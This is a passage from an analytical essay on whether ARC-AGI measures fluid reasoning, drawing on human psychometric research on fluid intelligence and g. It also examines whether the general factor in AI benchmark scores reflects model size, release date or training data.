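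If the 100 people had only 70 per cent of the spread of adults in general, *u* would be 1.43 and the correlation of .63 would rise to .76. If they had 1.2 times the general spread, the correlation would fall to .56. The formula assumes that the relation between the tests is a straight line with equal scatter at all levels, which is doubtful when many people get nearly everything right.

Scores on ARC tasks often have a restricted range, which lowers their correlations with other tests. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC-AGI-1 training problems to 40 people from a university job board and to 220 online workers. The standard deviation of accuracy was 10.2 percentage points in the university group and 16.6 in the online group. If a reasoning test correlated .63 with ARC scores among the online workers,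 the standard formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of about .45 in the university group, assuming the groups differed only in spread. Twenty-four of the 75 problems were eventually solved by everyone in the university group, so almost a third of the test contributed nothing to the differences in their accuracy.

Correcting for both error and a narrow range could raise the correlation from .63 to about .87. That would be strong evidence that ARC-AGI and the figural test measure much the same thing. Whether that is fluid reasoning would still depend mostly on what the figural test measures.

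### The same ability or the same format?

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Two tests can correlate because they measure the same ability or because they use the same method. In one of their examples, a 1937 study of drives in rats, the apparatus seemed to matter more than the drive. Hunger and thirst correlated .87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

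Human ability tests can have a similar problem. In the 1930s Robert Thorndike studied a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated only .23 to .31 with one another. The humour part correlated .48 with an ordinary comprehension test, and the mental states part correlated .47 with a vocabulary test. The test's name described its subject matter, but answering the questions depended more on language abilities.

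Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each. In this made-up example, the traits are reasoning and working memory, and the methods are tests with shapes and tests with words:

| | Reasoning, shapes | Reasoning, words | Memory, shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, words | .55 | | |
| Memory, shapes | .45 | .30 | |
| Memory, words | .30 | .45 | .55 |

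Tests with neither the ability nor the material in common correlate .30. Sharing the material raises the correlation to .45, and sharing the ability raises it to .55. Ability therefore matters more than material, as one would hope. Campbell and Fiske also want the relations among the abilities to follow the same pattern in every format, which takes at least three abilities to check. They found that real data rarely meet all these conditions.

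ARC-AGI and a figural reasoning test are meant to measure the same ability, and they also use the same kind of material. Chollet deliberately kept ARC close in format to tests such as Raven's matrices. Campbell and Fiske regard reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with agreement between very similar measures as evidence of reliability and agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. The .63 correlation falls somewhere between the two. The same correlation with a test of verbal syllogisms would be much better evidence that ARC-AGI measures fluid reasoning.

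Figural originality helps a little, because it also involves shapes. If comfort with shapes were the main cause of the .63 correlation, ARC-AGI should correlate fairly well with originality too. But this is a weak test, because originality rewards unusual answers and is easy to distinguish from the reasoning needed to find an ARC task's one right answer. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about social poise, which would be easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests but should also be distinct from leadership. The harder comparisons for ARC-AGI are with visual processing and working memory.

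Cronbach and Meehl show how little can be learned from one low correlation about what a test measures. They imagine a creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge and .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations, they conclude that at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity and, tentatively, that at least 36 per cent is relevant. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of that variance.

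By the same method, the .63 correlation would suggest that fluid reasoning accounts for at least 40 per cent of the variance in ARC-AGI scores. If the weak correlation with originality were, say, .20, and originality were unrelated to fluid reasoning, the upper limit would be 96 per cent. The lower limit may be too high, because ARC-AGI may share with the marker something other than fluid reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl give the same warning about their 36 per cent figure.

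Ahn and colleagues found no sign that practice with the format improved ARC scores. As the session went on, their online participants started drawing answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. Tiredness over two hours may have hidden some improvement, and the researchers had chosen problems whose rules overlapped as little as possible. The result is still modest evidence against the idea that people do well on ARC tasks mainly through practice with them.

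### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would give the same people ARC-AGI items and several markers of each ability that might matter. Three for each would allow a factor for every ability:

| Ability | Possible markers |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Matrices, verbal syllogisms, number series |
| Visual processing | Rotating blocks, imagining folded paper, finding a shape hidden in a pattern |
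| Working memory | Remembering numbers while checking equations, words while judging sentences, and positions while judging whether patterns are symmetrical |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Vocabulary, general information, naming pictured objects |

The working memory tests follow a standard design, which *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes. People have to remember something while doing another task, so that they can't rely on simply repeating it. The knowledge tests are included to show whether ARC-AGI correlates with the reasoning tests only through general ability.

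Visual processing is the hardest of the four to separate from the test format, because nearly every test of it uses shapes or pictures. The fluid reasoning markers therefore matter most for this comparison. If ARC-AGI loads highly on a factor shared by matrices, syllogisms and number series, skill with shapes can't fully explain that loading, because syllogisms contain no shapes.

Researchers should also divide the ARC-AGI items into at least three sets and score each set separately. They can then estimate an ARC factor free of random error and see how much of it the four abilities explain. A single total wouldn't let them separate random error from a stable skill that only ARC tasks require. Fifteen scores (twelve markers and three ARC sets) provide 105 correlations. A confirmatory model would assign each marker to one ability but let the ARC factor depend on all four.

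A sample of 100 people is too small to separate the contributions of different abilities to a benchmark score, because the abilities are correlated. Suppose fluid reasoning and working memory correlate .80 and together explain half of the variance in ARC-AGI scores. Even if researchers could measure both abilities perfectly, with 100 people the confidence interval for each ability's regression weight would extend about .23 on either side of the estimate. If the estimated weight for fluid reasoning were .40, the interval would run from .17 to .63. With 400 people, it would be about half as wide.

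Using several markers also protects against a bad one. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), students averaged only 1.12 out of 6 on a short matrix test that came without an example or guided practice. Their hesitation and comments suggested that many had not understood what to do. If ARC-AGI had correlated poorly with those scores, the fault could have been in the matrix test. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, the correlation can't show whether the problem lies in one of the tests or in the idea of the ability. With three markers, a faulty one would stand out because it would also correlate poorly with the other two.

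Even this design could distinguish ARC-AGI only from the abilities included in it. Campbell and Fiske compare the problem to proving that something does not exist, since there is always another unmeasured trait. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that psychologists rarely quantify construct validity in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A well-validated loading would be established only for people, so AI systems would need their own evidence.

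### Finding the rule or keeping it in mind

Thelen and Wilhelm contrast two possible limits on performance, rule induction and working memory. If induction is the limit, people fail because the right rule never occurs to them. If working memory is the limit, they can find each part of the rule but lose track of the parts while combining them or checking them against the examples. CHC counts induction as part of fluid reasoning and working memory as a separate broad ability, so what an ARC-AGI score means depends partly on which one limits performance.

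The correlation of .63 can't settle this, because figural reasoning tests also require people to keep several rules in mind, and working memory capacity strongly predicts reasoning. If ARC-AGI and the figural test each correlated .79 with working memory, that alone would produce a correlation of about .63 between them.

Ahn and colleagues scored each problem's difficulty by how many attempts people needed, and three raters judged the complexity of its rule on a three-point scale. In the online group, difficulty correlated .61 with rated complexity but had almost no correlation with the size of the test grid (.05), the number of colours (-.05) or the number of changes needed to draw the answer (.12). Ahn and colleagues conclude that performance depended mainly on inferring rules rather than on perceiving the grids or drawing answers, and they consider their problem set validated as a test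 of abstract reasoning.

But these correlations are across problems, and a factor loading depends on differences between people. All 75 problems use shapes on a grid. A demand that is the same in every problem can't explain why some are harder than others, but it can give some people an advantage on all of them. Ahn and colleagues gave no marker tests, so they could not check for this. The complexity ratings don't separate induction from working memory either. The raters based them on how many concepts a rule involved and how these interacted, and a rule with more interacting parts is harder both to discover and to keep in mind.

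People's mistakes are more revealing. On one problem that required completing a rotated pattern, 54 people answered correctly on their first attempt, but more gave one of three wrong answers. Overloaded memory should cause scattered slips, such as an occasional miscoloured cell. When many people produce the same wrong grid, they have probably applied the same wrong rule. This is fairly good evidence that induction at least partly limits their performance, though people could also give the same wrong answer because they forgot the same part of the right rule.

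The screen layout may have mattered too. The university group could see the examples while drawing their answers, and solved 89.5 per cent of the problems within three attempts. The online group had to switch between one screen with the examples and another for drawing, and solved 80.1 per cent. The extra demand on memory could explain some of that gap, but so could the difference between supervised volunteers and online workers.

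An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to one of three versions of the same tasks. One group would get the standard version, another could take notes with the examples always in view, and a third would be given the rule and only have to apply it. If 60 per cent of answers were right in the standard version, 63 per cent with notes and 95 per cent with the rule, induction would be the main limit. If notes alone raised the figure to 90 per cent, the main limit would be working memory. Everyone should also take working memory tests, because an aid that raises the average score may not change who does well. If differences in working memory explain why some people score higher on ARC, the correlation between working memory and ARC scores should be clearly lower among those who can take notes.

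Another candidate is splitting a problem into simpler parts and attending to each separately. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites work by Duncan and colleagues, who found that success on matrix problems depends partly on doing this. A person might have enough memory for every part and be able to find every rule, yet fail by trying to solve the whole grid at once. Showing such a person one part of the task at a time would help much more than notes would.

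The limit may also differ between versions of the benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, which often requires several steps of reasoning. Working memory probably matters more in the longer tasks, because people have to remember the result of one step while working on the next. A loading estimated from ARC-AGI-1 items might therefore be wrong for ARC-AGI-2.

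## Whether fluid reasoning can be told apart from general intelligence

If fluid reasoning and general intelligence don't differ in people, even a study with several markers of each ability couldn't show that ARC-AGI measures fluid reasoning rather than general intelligence. In a higher-order model, how much they differ depends on how strongly fluid reasoning (Gf) loads on *g*. If a benchmark loads .80 on Gf, then Gf explains 64 per cent of the benchmark's variance. If Gf loads .83 on *g*, 20 per cent of the benchmark's variance comes from the part of Gf that *g* doesn't explain. That share falls to 6 per cent if Gf loads .95 on *g*, and to zero if it loads 1. Large studies have produced estimates of Gf's loading on *g* from .83 to 1.

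If fluid reasoning's loading on the general factor is 1, researchers can still tell a reasoning benchmark from a vocabulary test or a test of rotating blocks. But saying that the benchmark measures fluid reasoning is then the same claim about people as saying that it mainly measures the general factor.

### The case that they are the same

Jan-Eric Gustafsson reported in 1984 that Gf loaded about 1 on *g*, and he concluded that the two were a single factor. This also gave him an answer to Horn's objection that *g* changes with the tests in the battery. If *g* is fluid reasoning, reasoning tests can identify it whatever else the battery contains.

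The largest body of data since then supports him. In 2020 Jacqueline Caemmerer and two colleagues analysed 66 subtests from six batteries, using scores from 3,927 people aged 6 to 18. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gf loaded .99 on *g* in that analysis, compared with .81 for comprehension-knowledge (Gc).

Cattell's investment theory offers a reason why fluid ability is so closely related to the general factor. Cattell had seen in early analyses that fluid ability loaded higher on that factor than knowledge did, although the conventional view was that knowledge should load highest. In his theory, children use fluid ability to learn, so knowledge in different fields correlates because the same reasoning helped to produce all of it. Even a vocabulary test partly measures how well someone has reasoned in the past, because people infer the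 meanings of most new words from context.

The three-test formula for loadings shows why this would make Gf and *g* identical. Suppose fluid reasoning correlates .80 with verbal knowledge and .70 with spatial skill, and is the only thing those two have in common. Verbal knowledge and spatial skill must then correlate .80 × .70 = .56 with each other, so fluid reasoning's loading on a general factor above all three is √(.80 × .70 / .56) = 1.

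The result changes if people have had unequal chances to learn. Suppose differences in schooling, unrelated to fluid reasoning, account for a fifth of the variance in both verbal knowledge and spatial skill. Their correlations with fluid reasoning fall to about .72 and .63, while their correlation with each other rises to about .65. The loading of fluid reasoning on *g* drops to about .83.

Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, tested this prediction on about 3,570 people whom Swedish employment offices had assessed for vocational training. They had scores from 17 tests of four broad abilities, although nobody took all 17. They grouped people by where each person had received basic schooling.

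| Group | People | Loading of Gf on *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Schooled in Sweden | 2,358 | .98 |
| European immigrants | 620 | .99 |
| Non-European immigrants | 591 | .98 |
| Everyone together | about 3,570 | .83 |

The loading did not differ significantly from 1 within any group, but it clearly did in the mixed sample. The groups also differed in the way the theory requires. The two immigrant groups averaged 1.8 and 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on the knowledge factor, which consisted mostly of Swedish reading and vocabulary, but only .1 and .4 below it on fluid reasoning.

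The drop in the mixed sample is weaker support for investment theory than it seems. Tests in Swedish will add differences in knowledge that have little to do with reasoning, regardless of why Gf and *g* coincided within the groups. The loadings near 1 are more informative, but they don't show how the children learned.

Studies that follow people over time test investment theory more directly. Kvist and Gustafsson acknowledge that such studies have generally failed to find the expected effect of earlier fluid reasoning on later knowledge. In perhaps the most thorough of them, published in 2004, Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle asked whether people invest fluid ability in crystallized abilities. Sarraf and colleagues quote their conclusion that "the answer seems to be negative". So Gf may well be very close to *g* in people of similar background, but investment theory is a doubtful explanation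 of why.

### Carroll's objection and the choice of tests

In his 2003 analyses of the Woodcock-Johnson, Carroll tested Gustafsson's view as well as Horn's. He found a fluid reasoning factor in addition to *g*, which he said tended to discredit Gustafsson's view that the two are identical. But as McGrew points out, Carroll did not reject that view completely. The reasoning tests had high loadings on *g* and low ones on the separate factor, and Carroll conceded that this might be why Gustafsson had found it hard to distinguish fluid reasoning from *g*.

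The separate factor also depended heavily on one test. In the analysis of 29 tests, Concept Formation loaded .54 on it, Analysis-Synthesis .21 and a verbal analogies test .05. The factor may therefore be mostly skill at Concept Formation.

Kvist and Gustafsson suggest that Carroll did not find a perfect relationship between fluid reasoning and *g* because his data ran from kindergarten to adulthood, and people of such different ages have had very different opportunities to learn. This is reasonable, but McGrew's later analysis of 46 tests counts against it. Everyone in that sample was between 14 and 19, and fluid reasoning still loaded only .83 on *g*. Comprehension-knowledge (.89), reading and writing (.88), quantitative knowledge (.88) and working memory (.85) loaded higher.

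A better explanation may be that the two studies used "fluid reasoning" for different sets of tests. In the Swedish study, five tests belonged mainly to the Gf factor. One was Raven's matrices, and the other four used numbers: two number series tests, a test of building equations from given numbers, and arithmetic problems. In McGrew's main analysis, the number tests grouped with mathematical knowledge, and the fluid reasoning factor depended mostly on Concept Formation and the spoken directions test. Number tests may be closer to *g* than tests of sorting pictures by a rule. If so, both results could be correct, but neither would show how a factor with a good mixture of verbal, numerical and figural reasoning would behave.

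### Could the studies have found a difference?

A study can also fail to distinguish Gf from *g* because it is too small. A study's statistical power is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, and researchers usually want at least .80. Matzke, Dolan and Molenaar (2010), in *The Issue of Power in the Identification of “g” with Lower-Order Factors*, calculated the power to reject the hypothesis that a broad ability and *g* correlate perfectly. They built models in which the true correlation was below 1, derived the correlations each model implied between tests, and fitted a false model to those correlations in which the correlation between the broad ability and *g* was exactly 1. The worse the false model fits, the fewer people a study needs to reject it.

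The table gives the number of people needed for a power of .80. The broad ability explains about a third of the variance on average in the "weak" tests, and about 70 to 75 per cent in the "strong" ones.

| True loading on *g* | Two weak tests per ability | Four weak tests | Two strong tests | Four strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 3,016 | 974 | 221 | 106 |
| .90 | 853 | 268 | 66 | 30 |
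| .80 | 249 | 77 | 24 | 10 |

Real subtests are closer to the weak ones. Matzke and colleagues cite averages of about 45 per cent for two well-known batteries for children.

They then reconstructed 14 models from five publications that had reported a perfect or nearly perfect correlation between *g* and some narrower factor. Where a publication had reported a loading of 1, they assumed that the true value was .95. The power to detect that difference was below .30 in 11 of the 14 models. Gustafsson's 1984 study, with 981 people and 18 test scores, had higher power than most, at .60, but would still have missed the difference four times in ten.

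Kvist and Gustafsson's study was not among the five, but its published results allow a similar check. In the Swedish-schooled group, the test of whether the loading of .98 differed from 1 gave a chi-square of .32. This implies a standard error of about .035, so the true loading could be as low as about .91, in which case about 17 per cent of the variance in fluid reasoning would be independent of *g*. The two immigrant groups were much smaller, so their results are compatible with a wider range of loadings.

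Low statistical power is a good reason not to claim that fluid reasoning and *g* are identical, but it isn't evidence that they differ much. The one model with ample power (.99), from a 42-test study by Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard, also had fluid reasoning almost perfectly correlated with *g*. The analysis of 3,927 young people is hard to dismiss as too small, too. The power argument is mostly about whether fluid reasoning's loading on *g* is 1 or .95, and a loading of .95 would leave very little for a benchmark of fluid reasoning to measure apart from *g*.

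Even a true correlation of 1 between fluid reasoning and *g* would not make them the same thing. Matzke and colleagues point out that if height and weight correlated perfectly in a group of children of varied ages, they would still be different properties. They add that if *g* were identical to a well-defined ability, psychologists would no longer need *g* as a cause. Sarraf and colleagues describe the statistical finding more modestly, saying that *g* accounts for more or less everything the reasoning tests share.

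### What a matrix test measures

These results concern factors, and a single test is a much less exact measure. Raven's Progressive Matrices is the obvious test to examine, since Spearman's theory guided its design and many psychologists treat it as the model test of *g*.

In the Swedish data, Raven's loads .65 on a general factor that stands for both Gf and *g*, and .26 on a separate visual factor. The general factor accounts for 42 per cent of its variance and the visual factor for 7 per cent. The remaining 51 per cent is unique to the test. Raven's loads lower on the general factor than both number series tests, the arithmetic problems, the equation test and a test of following written instructions.

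Gilles Gignac, who later co-wrote the study of 591 language models, separated fluid reasoning from *g* in a 2015 analysis of Raven's. He estimated that about 50 per cent of the variance in Raven's scores comes from *g*, 10 per cent from a fluid reasoning factor independent of *g*, and 25 per cent from reliable skill specific to the test. The remaining 15 per cent or so is error.

The specific skill matters most for a benchmark with one kind of task. Adding more matrices reduces error but not the influence of skill at matrices. If the test were long enough to remove all error, the shares would be about 59 per cent for *g*, 12 per cent for separate fluid reasoning and 29 per cent for the specific skill.

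Combining different kinds of reasoning test gives a better measure of fluid reasoning as a whole, but it doesn't change the ratio of *g* to separate fluid reasoning. Suppose a researcher averages scores on matrices, syllogisms and number series, each with the shares that Gignac found for Raven's, and the three specific skills are unrelated. The unique part falls from 40 per cent of each test to 18 per cent of the average, while *g* rises to 68 per cent and separate fluid reasoning to 14. The ratio is still five to one, and adding more reasoning tests of this kind would not change it.

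### Why knowledge tests load so highly on *g*

Reasoning tests often don't have the highest loadings on *g*, although one might expect them to if fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to *g*. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013) pooled 23 twin studies with 7,852 people and found that the more a subtest depends on culture, the more variance it shares with general intelligence. One way to measure that dependence is to count the items a publisher has to change when adapting the test for another country. Vocabulary tests need many changes, while matrix tests need hardly any.

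Sarraf and colleagues call this the *g* paradox and show both parts of it in Caemmerer's data. The figures are corrected for the subtests' reliability.

| | Loading of the broad ability on *g* | Average loading of its 12 subtests on *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | .99 | .66 |
| Comprehension-knowledge | .81 | .71 |

The two columns are compatible because a subtest's loading on *g* is its loading on the broad factor multiplied by that factor's loading on *g*. Dividing the second column by the first shows that the subtests load on average .67 on fluid reasoning and .88 on comprehension-knowledge. Knowledge subtests correlate so strongly with one another that their average loading on *g* is higher than that of fluid reasoning subtests, even though the knowledge factor itself is more weakly related to *g*.

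Kvist and Gustafsson attribute the weaker correlations among reasoning tests to the larger amount of test-specific skill in them. They cite a 1998 study that split each test in a Swedish military battery into halves to separate specific skill from error. The specific part was much larger in the reasoning and spatial tests than in the verbal ones. Specific skill lowers a test's loading on *g*, but it doesn't affect the broad factor's loading on *g*, because that factor contains only what the tests share.

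Sarraf and colleagues accept a similar view and extend it. In their account, fluid reasoning depends on several real mechanisms, such as working memory and attention control, and no single test can draw on all of them without becoming too hard for most people. Knowledge depends on the overall quality of widely distributed brain networks, and almost any broad test of knowledge reflects that quality. They infer that there are two general factors. One is a cause of test scores and coincides with fluid reasoning. The other only summarizes many separate influences on individual tests and is most visible in tests of knowledge.

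The evidence for the second factor is weak. Sarraf and colleagues argue that an ordinary hierarchy predicts no gap like the one between .71 and .66, so even a small gap matters for theory. But a higher-order model allows any pattern of differences in *g* loadings between the subtests of different broad abilities.

Their network analysis adds little. They linked two subtests whenever the correlation between them was above a cutoff, which linked 97 per cent of the possible pairs of knowledge tests and 55 per cent of the possible pairs of reasoning tests. Tests that load .88 on a common factor will correlate more strongly than tests that load .67, so the difference in density follows from the difference in loadings.

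The genetic evidence is more independent. In four large studies of adults, Sarraf and colleagues measured how strongly a genetic general factor was linked to each subtest after removing the part of the link that ran through measured *g*. The remaining links were stronger for knowledge tests, but only by .04 on average. The difference varied a good deal between studies, and one study showed none. Two of the researchers decided themselves which tests counted as knowledge and which as reasoning.

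In one of the four studies, 14 of 20 direct links were positive. The paper gives the chance probability of this as .037, but that is the probability of exactly 14. The relevant probability, of 14 or more, is .058.

The order of the loadings also depends on the method. Kvist and Gustafsson calculated loadings on the general factor for the same people, once with a single factor and once with separate factors for knowledge, visual processing and speed.

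| Test | One factor only | With separate factors |
|---|---|---|
| Number series (the easier of the two) | .61 | .84 |
| Raven's matrices | .50 | .65 |
| Antonyms | .72 | .61 |
| Reading | .72 | .51 |

The verbal tests appear to be better measures of *g* than the reasoning tests in a one-factor model, but the reasoning tests appear better in a four-factor model. The one-factor model fitted very badly (an RMSEA of .12), and its general factor absorbed much of what the verbal tests share. This can't explain the pattern in Caemmerer's data, because that model had separate factors. But many studies take the first factor from a battery and call it *g*, and a reasoning test's loading in such a study will probably be too low.

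### What a single reasoning test can show

The human evidence supports the claim that a good reasoning test substantially measures *g* and that a large part of its score is specific to that test, but not the claim that a single test measures fluid reasoning as opposed to *g*. The part of the variance in Raven's scores that could justify the latter claim is about a tenth in Gignac's figures and too small to detect in the Swedish groups.

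This applies to ARC-AGI as well. Its correlation of .63 with a figural reasoning test is what one would expect whether it measures fluid reasoning or *g*, and adding more reasoning tests would not change that. A study that also included tests of other abilities could check whether ARC-AGI still correlates with the reasoning tests once *g* is removed. With 100 people and ordinary subtests, it would probably miss that correlation even if it existed.

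The answer could also depend on who takes the test. If a benchmark loaded .80 on fluid reasoning, between 2 and 3 per cent of its variance would come from fluid reasoning apart from *g* among people who had all been to school in Sweden. With the same puzzles, the figure would be 20 per cent in Kvist and Gustafsson's mixed sample, where *g* would partly reflect who had had the chance to learn Swedish.

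## What the general factor among AI models is

In people, a reasoning test that turns out to measure *g* still measures something close to reasoning ability. The same may not be true of AI models, whose general factor might come from a single ability, from differences in size, release date or training data, or from developers working to improve everything at once. Haznitrama and colleagues favour the single-ability explanation, and take the single factor in their ten benchmarks as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. They could be right, but the other causes could also produce a large first factor.

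### A general factor without a general ability

In Godfrey Thomson's sampling model, a strong general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small elements that vary independently from person to person, and a test score is the sum of 60 of them, chosen at random. A second test score is the sum of 60 elements chosen independently from the same 100. On average, the two tests share 36 elements, which is 60 per cent of the 60 in each. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 60, and the covariance between the tests is the number of elements they share. Their correlation is therefore about 36/60, or .60.

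Tests can also draw on different numbers of elements. If one test uses a share *p*₁ of them and another uses *p*₂, the same working gives an average correlation of:

*r*₁₂ = √*p*₁ × √*p*₂

This has the same form as the one-factor model, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A test that uses 80 of the 100 elements will seem to load .89 on a general factor, and one that uses 50 will seem to load .71. The loadings reflect only the share of elements each test uses. The overlaps vary by chance (two tests of 60 elements usually share between 31 and 41), but the correlations stay clearly positive.

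Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, write that Thomson had realised by 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's interpretation. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of Thomson's and Spearman's models, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works. An online notebook, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests a possible way to tell them apart. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, the scores would, without noise, lie on a flat surface with only a few dimensions. Thomson's model has no such limit if there are more elements than tests. But real scores contain noise, so they would not lie exactly on the surface under either model.

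Two newer theories also do not assume a general ability. In mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities that start out unrelated help one another grow. For example, reading improves vocabulary, and a better vocabulary makes reading easier. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's theory. According to this theory, each test requires several mental processes, and a few of these, such as control of attention, are needed for nearly all tests. A person who is weak in one of these shared processes will therefore do worse on most of the battery.

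All three ideas could apply to AI models. Almost all text benchmarks require a model to read a long question, keep track of the task and answer in the right format, so a model that is bad at any of these will lose marks on almost all of them. Learning to program might also make a model better at arithmetic.

### Model size

Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so size alone could make benchmark scores correlate. Researchers usually measure size by the logarithm of the number of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. If two benchmarks each correlate .70 with log size and have no other connection, they will correlate .70 × .70 = .49 with each other.

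A partial correlation is what remains between two variables after removing what a third explains. With *s* for log size, it is:

(*r*₁₂ - *r*₁ₛ*r*₂ₛ) / √((1 - *r*₁ₛ²)(1 - *r*₂ₛ²))

For these two benchmarks the numerator is .49 - .49, so the partial correlation is zero. If they had correlated .64 instead, the partial correlation would be .15/.51, or .29, and something besides size would have to account for the remaining correlation.

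Kearns tested whether model size explains the general factor, using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was .64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's scores from log size and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to .48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a total of 19. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but the tasks remain about as closely correlated as human ability tests are.

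Scale in a broader sense might still explain the rest. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of the computing power used to train a model, because two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training. Suppose computing power is the only thing the tasks have in common and correlates .80 with each. The tasks will then correlate .64 with one another. If parameter count correlates .70 with computing power, it will correlate .56 with each task, and controlling for it will leave a partial correlation of .48 between tasks. These made-up figures reproduce both of Kearns's averages. Other explanations could reproduce them too, but a correlation that remains after controlling for parameter count is not enough to rule out scale.

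Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the general factor is an illusion created by leaving size out of the factor model. The evidence is that the leading factor's share of the variance explained by the factors falls from 72 per cent in an ordinary model of the raw scores to 41 per cent in Kearns's preferred model, which includes size. A second factor in that model accounts for 36 per cent.

But the preferred model also transforms the scores. It corrects them for guessing and stretches the top and bottom of the scale, because going from 90 to 95 per cent is usually harder than going from 50 to 55. On a test with four answer choices, the transformation makes the gain from 90 to 95 about 2.7 times as large as the gain from 50 to 55. Kearns also fitted a model with transformed scores and no size term, and its leading factor also has 41 per cent.

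| Scores | Size included? | Share of the leading factor | Share of the second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% |

The transformation therefore explains most of the fall, and adding size afterwards hardly changes the shares. Although the leading factor is smaller, a general factor may remain in the correlations between factors, which Kearns allowed. In the preferred model, size explains between 38 and 55 per cent of the variance in each of the three largest factors. If size alone connected the first two, they would still correlate about .46.

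The claim that the general factor is a stand-in for size is also hard to reconcile with Kearns's own figures. Size explains less than half (47 per cent) of the variance in the dominant factor from the raw scores. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, it explained only 25 per cent. Including size improved Kearns's results on a criterion that balances fit against complexity, but this shows only that size helps predict scores, which nobody disputes.

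A more basic objection to controlling for size is that size may be one of the causes of ability. People with more muscle tend to lift more in every exercise. If researchers compared only people with the same amount of muscle, the correlations between exercises would shrink, but that would not show that strength isn't real. Similarly, if being larger makes a network reason better, controlling for size removes real differences in reasoning.

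Alternatively, size might improve many separate abilities. A larger network might store more facts, make fewer arithmetic errors and follow longer sentences, each for a different reason. The benchmark scores could then correlate exactly as they would if size raised one ability that all the benchmarks require. Kearns calls size an "upstream cause" when explaining the model but acknowledges that observational data of this kind can't support a causal claim.

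### Release date

Epoch AI warns that a general factor could also come from mixing old and new models. One of its examples, METR Time Horizons, measures the length of tasks a model can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

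David Krakauer measured the effect in the 19 models and five benchmarks of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Release date explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed a straight-line trend over time, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging .71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

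So the general factor is more than the difference between old models and new ones. The rest could still reflect size, because companies often release small and large models together, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Kearns's analysis controls for size but not for date. Controlling for both would be more informative, but it would have the same problem with causes. Later models are better partly because developers have found better methods, and those methods may improve a real general ability, so controlling for date could remove some of the differences in that ability.

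Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been declining since early 2024. He divided the models into four periods and analysed the same four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
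| From September 2024 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company was improving its models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, so all abilities rose together. Companies then began to specialise, and a second dimension may have emerged, separating models that search for an answer step by step from those that rely on what they have learned.

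The fall to 64 per cent rests on only four models, and Krakauer calls the second dimension suggestive. To check what chance alone could produce, he ran a parallel analysis of seven models on four benchmarks, and the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With four models it would do so far more often. The result for the last period is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one.

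The earlier drop, from 92 to 80 per cent, is based on slightly more data. But a single correlation of .73 among seven models has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about -.05 to .96, and averaging six correlations from the same seven models is only somewhat more precise. The models in the second period also ranged more widely in ability. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the first component never fell below 90 per cent.

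### Training data

Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which might make their scores correlate. But the overlap itself can't do this, because if every model had learned from the same text in the same way, the text could not explain why some models score higher than others. Differences in training data can explain this. A model trained on more good text of every kind will probably improve at everything, which strengthens the general factor. A model trained heavily for one benchmark will improve mainly on that benchmark, which weakens the factor.

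Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the second effect. Before testing each of 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, they trained it further on that benchmark's practice questions, using the same questions for every model. They reasoned that a model whose developers had already prepared it for the test would lose most of its advantage once the others were prepared too.

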